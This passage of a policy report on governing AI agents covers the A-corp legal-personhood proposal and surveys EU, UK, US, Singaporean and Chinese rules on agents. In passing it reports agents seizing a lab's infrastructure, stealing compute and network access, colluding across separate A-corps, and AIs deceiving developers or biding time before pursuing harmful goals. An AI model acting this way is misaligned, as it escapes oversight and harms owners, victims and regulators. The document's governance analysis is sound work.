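Agents may not have to buy their resources. During the events around the Hugging Face attack, agents took control of parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, and the agents in the network case used a neighbour's connection without paying. Arbel and colleagues argue that a model that copied itself out of a laboratory would struggle without an A-corp, because companies would be reluctant to sell computing power to something they couldn't sue. That reluctance would slow down only agents that buy their computing power rather than steal it.

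### Several A-corps with one set of goals

Even if all of this worked, each A-corp would be internally coherent but not necessarily distinct from the others. Suppose two households own separate A-corps, both run by the same version of Claude. If each instance cares only about its own success, they are like the indifferent twins, and a fine on one deters that one. If both want the same outcome and neither minds who achieves it, they are like the devoted twins despite being registered separately, and one could take the legal risks while the other keeps the money.

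Courts can already reverse some transfers people make to escape their creditors, and Arbel and colleagues cite the American law on this. But that law depends on someone noticing the transfer, and the two A-corps might never exchange any money, because each could expect the other to carry on with the shared goal. To decide whether they were one agent, a court would have to investigate their goals, which A-corps were supposed to make unnecessary.

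Agents could also set up many A-corps to divide their assets. Arbel and colleagues expect registration fees and capital requirements to discourage this, and point out that AT&T hasn't created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But they also describe how people hide behind subsidiaries of subsidiaries, so these costs don't deter everyone, and an agent could probably do the paperwork faster than a person.

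### Crime, betrayal and concentrated power

The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki wants to ban algorithms from running businesses. According to Arbel and colleagues, he argues that such businesses would be useful mostly for crime, and worries that they would move to the countries with the loosest rules. Requiring a registered human owner partly addresses the crime problem, since a criminal gains less from a company that police can trace to its owner, but criminals can pay someone else to sign. To address the risk of businesses moving abroad, Arbel and colleagues would rely on access to American customers and computing power, which a foreign A-corp could get only by meeting American standards. That gives the United States influence over A-corps that need its market, but much less over one that sells stolen data elsewhere.

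A ban would have problems too. Arbel and colleagues cite the legal scholar Shawn Bayern, who argues that software can already control an ordinary company through private agreements. If he is right, a ban would also have to cover existing kinds of company, and unregistered agents would still act without any company.

Legal personhood may also add little. A person can already put $10,000 into an ordinary company, let an agent spend it under a signed permission, and leave the company to pay for any harm. That provides thin identity and a fund for victims without creating a new kind of legal person. The A-corp mainly adds duties to register and to show a certificate, which a legislature could impose directly on deployers. Personhood isn't enough on its own either, because an A-corp with no assets, or one whose agents ignore the risk of losing them, has the same legal status as a careful one.

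Maarten Herbosch, also a legal scholar, argued in 2025 that personhood for agents had little appeal because they were still limited and needed constant human guidance. Arbel and colleagues call that observation dated, and they are right that agents now finish longer tasks. But an agent that works alone for a week still has a deployer who chose to start it, so longer tasks don't by themselves create a need for a new legal person.

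Safety researchers have a more serious concern, which is that an AI might behave well for years until it is strong enough to pursue harmful goals openly, and an A-corp would let it build up resources in the meantime. Arbel and colleagues reply that such an AI would seek resources anyway, and that the state can at least see and confiscate what an A-corp owns. An A-corp that prospers legally also has more to lose by breaking the rules, and other A-corps that benefit from trade would have a reason to help stop one that did.

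The point about visibility is good if the state acts before the A-corp becomes too powerful to confront. The hope that A-corps will restrain one another is weaker. If most of them run on a few models, they may share the goal that leads one of them to turn hostile, and would then have no reason to stop it. Arbel and colleagues suggest, as a remedy for concentrated power, that voters could require developers to vary how they train their models so that AIs don't all end up with the same goals. This may matter even more for getting A-corps to restrain one another.

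The last objection is that successful A-corps could come to control much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that without A-corps, the profits from automation might go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and share out the money, and voters could keep them out of critical sectors or let them grow only as they earn trust. These policies are possible, but they depend on the political system remaining independent of its richest members. Human-owned companies already lobby against taxes and regulations, and an A-corp that needs resources to pursue its goals would have the same reason to do so.

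## What laws and standards require so far

The laws covered here place duties on the companies that develop, sell or use AI. None of them makes an AI agent a legal person, as the A-corp would, or provides a way to count agents. Legislators wrote most of them with chatbots, large models or ordinary products in mind, so some fit agents much better than others.

### Which agents the EU AI Act covers

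The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, doesn't define "agent". Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, consider the omission deliberate, because the Act regulates AI systems whatever their internal design. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent is normally an AI system with a general-purpose model inside it, so the rules for both apply. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

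Two companies can therefore be responsible for one agent. The developer is responsible for the model, and the company that puts the agent on the market, which the Act calls the provider, is responsible for the whole system. Developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). If a model can act autonomously or use tools, the Commission may classify it as posing "systemic risk", and its developer then has to assess and manage that risk.

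The Act's strictest duties for AI systems apply only to those it classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because of their use, for example in recruitment, credit scoring, education or law enforcement. Others are safety components of products such as lifts, or are themselves regulated products, such as medical devices. In Nannini and colleagues' survey of common agents, one that ranks job applicants is high-risk and one that handles refunds for a shop usually isn't, although both are typically language models that call tools. These duties probably wouldn't apply to the cheesecake assistant either, even though it can spend money.

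General-purpose agents are harder to classify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classifies them by the purpose the provider describes in its manuals, contracts and advertising. If these present an agent as suitable for almost anything and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the agent counts as high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. An assistant sold as able to do "any office task" could be high-risk because an office might use it to screen job applicants.

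The draft also covers "complex or agentic systems", according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The draft treats a main agent and the subagents it directs towards one high-risk decision as a single system, so a company can't avoid the rules by dividing recruitment among five agents. This is a sensible answer to the counting problem for agents under one provider, but it is harder to apply to a team from several companies, like the one in Arbel and colleagues' network case. The guidelines won't bind courts, and the Commission hadn't adopted a final version by 20 November.

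### Logs, oversight and monitoring after sale

Three of the high-risk duties closely resemble proposals for governing agents. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help people recognise when the system becomes dangerous or changes substantially, and monitor it both after sale and in the deployer's own business. Providers and deployers must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Six months would have been long enough to investigate the Hugging Face attack, but it may be too short to reveal bias in a hiring agent. Article 12 doesn't specify whether an agent's log must contain every tool call or only the important decisions.

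The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs, with oversight measures that match its risks, autonomy and setting. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, override or reverse its output, and stop it with a button or something similar.

The system must also halt "in a safe state", which is a demanding requirement for an agent. An agent that stops halfway through rebooking passengers, or leaves its subagents running, wouldn't meet it. But Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. Unless another law forbids it, a recruitment agent could reject 500 applicants overnight if regulators accept a review the next morning as effective oversight.

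Article 14 also addresses people's tendency to trust automated output too readily. The provider must help them stay aware of this tendency, but the article sets no minimum for how many bad actions they must catch. Anthropic's experiment, in which most testers approved a dangerous command, suggests that awareness alone won't achieve much.

Article 72 requires the provider to have a plan for monitoring a system after sale, by collecting and analysing data on its performance throughout its life. Where relevant, this includes data on its interaction with other AI systems. The monitoring could cover problems that arise only when agents interact, such as collusion between pricing agents. But the provider depends on its customers for much of the data and may have none on another company's agent.

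These three duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, moved the date to 2 December 2027. Regulated products and their safety components have until 2 August 2028. National authorities will enforce most of the duties, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and a lower cap for small companies. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, generally has sole responsibility when one company develops both the model and the system. For example, it would usually oversee an agent that OpenAI builds on its own model, but not a start-up's agent built on the same model, which would usually be a national authority's responsibility.

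### Where product rules fit badly

The Act assumes that a provider checks a finished product and then sells it, but an agent may acquire new memories, tools and habits every week. A change that the provider didn't plan for can count as a "substantial modification", which requires a new assessment, but it is unclear when gradual change in an agent's behaviour reaches that point. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently meet the Act's requirements. That reading is strict, but it follows from the duty to monitor, because a provider can't show that an agent still complies without knowing how the agent has changed.

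The transition rule has a similar weakness. It exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, except those meant for use by public authorities, until their design changes significantly. That makes sense for a lift controller, but an agent can behave quite differently when given a new prompt or tool, and its provider could argue that the design hasn't changed.

Much of the technical detail is also missing. The AI Act relies on harmonised standards, which are official specifications that a company can follow to be presumed compliant. The October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the standards bodies have published only one for high-risk systems, on how providers manage quality. The others, including those on logging and oversight, are still in development.

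The Act also generally exempts research and testing before release, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of OpenAI's own tests, so the high-risk duties probably wouldn't have covered them even if those duties had already applied. The rules for models with systemic risk are more likely to cover such agents. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

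Contracts can fill some of the gaps between companies, though not when an agent contacts a company, such as an airline, without any prior agreement. Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026) recommends that customers use contracts to define each party's role, the agent's technical controls, the level of human oversight and who pays for the agent's actions. The Digital Omnibus requires the provider of a high-risk system to have written agreements with its suppliers of models and tools.

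### What already applies in Europe

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* gives the example of a telephone hotline, which must announce at the start of a call that an AI is speaking. This kind of disclosure is the simplest identifier that Chan and colleagues describe. But the duty concerns systems that interact directly with people. An agent that fills in an airline's web form is dealing with software, so the airline probably still wouldn't learn that the buyer is an agent.

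Data protection law applies to almost every agent, because prompts, logs and memories usually contain personal data. National authorities enforce it and can impose fines. Nannini and colleagues report that the Spanish authority advises against letting an agent do three things at once without human oversight: process untrusted input, access sensitive data, and act on its own in ways that affect people. The grocery assistant that disclosed its user's surgery did all three if it also read open web pages. The Spanish advice is only guidance, but a company that ignores it may find it harder to defend itself after a leak.

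The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Injured people don't have to prove that the producer was negligent, only that a defect caused the damage. Nannini and colleagues use the example of a financial agent whose outdated information costs a client money. The example is doubtful, because the directive compensates for injury and for damage to property or data, but not for purely financial loss, such as the price of an unwanted plane ticket.

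On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would deal directly with agents that buy things, described in William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026). On first use, consumers would choose whether to confirm every contract, only some contracts (such as those above a certain price), or none. If the agent's provider receives a payment for proposing a contract, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation, whatever the user had chosen. That would address the agent that picks the fare with the highest commission, at least when the commission goes to its own provider. Using an agent wouldn't waive any consumer rights. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text, and the rules would apply a year after it enters into force.

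Regulators in the United Kingdom are applying existing law to AI agents. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) describes their response to Muse, Meta's personal agent. In a joint letter of 16 November, they said companies should check their agents against existing rules before launch and again when the product changes. The financial regulator looks at what an agent does, so a budgeting assistant that starts to recommend loans may need a licence. This approach suits agents better than the EU's emphasis on intended purpose, since an update can change what an agent does without changing how its provider describes it. Meta has also agreed to report to the data protection regulator as Muse develops, but that arrangement is voluntary.

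### American states

The United States has no comparable federal law, so the binding rules on advanced AI come from the states. They cover the largest developers and catastrophic risks, not everyday mistakes by agents.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, as Tam explains in *United States*. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law covers the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, including by evading the control of its developer or user.

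The statute doesn't specify which copy of the model has to evade control. In OpenAI's tests, only some of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. If one copy evades control and the others don't, the developer could report either that the model evaded control or that one faulty run did. It would be safer to count evasion by any copy, because a single copy can cause the harm.

California's SB 53 imposes a narrow duty to report critical incidents. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI may therefore not have had to report the Hugging Face attack under SB 53. But large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use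 internally. Those summaries could cover agents that never become products, which the EU's high-risk rules mostly don't cover.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is similar to California's SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents, rather than the 15 days California normally allows. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, which matters because a company's own incident reports depend on what it notices and chooses to disclose. But the audits will check compliance, and a company can comply fully with a weak safety framework. Connecticut's narrower law protects whistleblowers and requires internal channels for reporting risks.

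Several bipartisan bills in Congress would add audits, tests before release, and ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems, but none has passed. PYMNTS's *Sen. Mark Warner Plans Bill to Regulate AI Agents* (2026) reported in June that Warner was preparing a bill specifically about AI agents.

### Official guidance in the United States and Asia

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, is working on credentials for AI agents. In its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST asks companies questions such as how AI agents differ from other software agents and which identity standards might need to change. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the proposed project would adapt existing standards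 such as OAuth and examine logs that trace an action to the agent and then to the person who delegated the authority.

Otsuka and colleagues found that no deployed protocol could prove this chain after three or four handovers. NIST can help companies agree on a solution, but its standards become binding only when a law, a regulator or a contract requires them.

Singapore has gone further with guidance written for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access in advance, make particular people accountable for it, test and monitor it, and tell users what they are responsible for. It also recommends human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. Of the official documents here, it is the closest to Shavit and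 colleagues' seven practices. The framework is voluntary, but organisations are still responsible for their agents under ordinary law.

China has binding rules, but they mostly concern services and content. Since September 2025, providers have had to put visible labels and hidden markers on AI-generated text, pictures, sound and video. These labels don't help a shop that receives an order from an agent. Rules on humanlike AI services followed in July 2026, according to the *South China Morning Post*. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, leads enforcement.

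### Promises by the companies

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reports that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Because the accord is voluntary, no agency can fine a company for ignoring it. The Federal Trade Commission might be able to use its general power against deceptive practices if a company publicly and falsely claims to follow the accord, but that remedy would be slow and uncertain.

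Earlier that month, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. This could solve a problem Wijk and colleagues had at OpenAI, where they could request records but not retrieve them. The value of this access depends on whether evaluators can search the records themselves and publish their findings without the company's consent. No regulator enforces these pledges either, and a company could withdraw access if the findings became embarrassing.

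### What developers disclose in practice

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, the second edition of the index, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined what companies had disclosed about 30 widely used agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio, before most of these duties began. They looked for 45 pieces of information on each agent, 1,350 in total, in public documents and correspondence with developers. They found nothing for 227 of these. The gaps were largest for safety, where 135 of 240 entries were empty.

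| What developers document | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A stable name and network addresses that let websites recognise the agent | 7 |
| A digital signature on the agent's web requests | 1 |
| Detailed records of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A sandbox or similar isolation | 9 |
| Results of the company's own safety tests | 5 |
| Safety testing by outsiders | 3 |

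Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that 21 of the 30 agents tell people by default that they are dealing with an AI. Six agents identified themselves to websites as ordinary Chrome browsers. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests, which shows that signing is practical for a large company. Four agents had no documented way to stop them, even though they run without supervision.

Staufer and colleagues didn't test the agents, so an empty entry may mean the company has a safeguard but hasn't described it. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The figures aren't directly comparable with those for the 67 agents in the first edition, because the new edition covers fewer, more prominent products.

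The Index also stops at 31 December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect and seven months before Article 50 did, so it can't show whether companies comply with either. If Article 50 works, the next edition should record more notices to users. Signed web requests may stay rare, because none of the laws described here requires them.

### Proposals and instruments

Readable reasoning has the least legal support. The closest rule is Article 14, which requires that overseers be able to interpret a high-risk system's output but doesn't require access to its chain of thought.

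| Proposal | Duty in force | Adopted, applies later | Guidance or promise | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for agents' actions | EU product liability, for products sold after 9 December 2026 | None | Contracts between companies | A-corps |
| Identifiers | EU notice to people; China's content labels | None | NIST's concept paper | Agent cards and public registries |
| Readable reasoning | None | EU duty to make output interpretable, from December 2027 | None | Access to chains of thought for auditors |
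| Limits and human approval | EU data protection law, indirectly | EU override and stop button, from December 2027 | Singapore's framework; Spain's advice on risky combinations | EU choice of when an agent must ask before buying |
| Logs, monitoring and audits | California's incident reports | New York's incident reports, 2027; EU logs and monitoring after sale, from December 2027; Illinois's audits, 2028 | White House accord; embedded evaluators | Federal bills on audits and incident reports |
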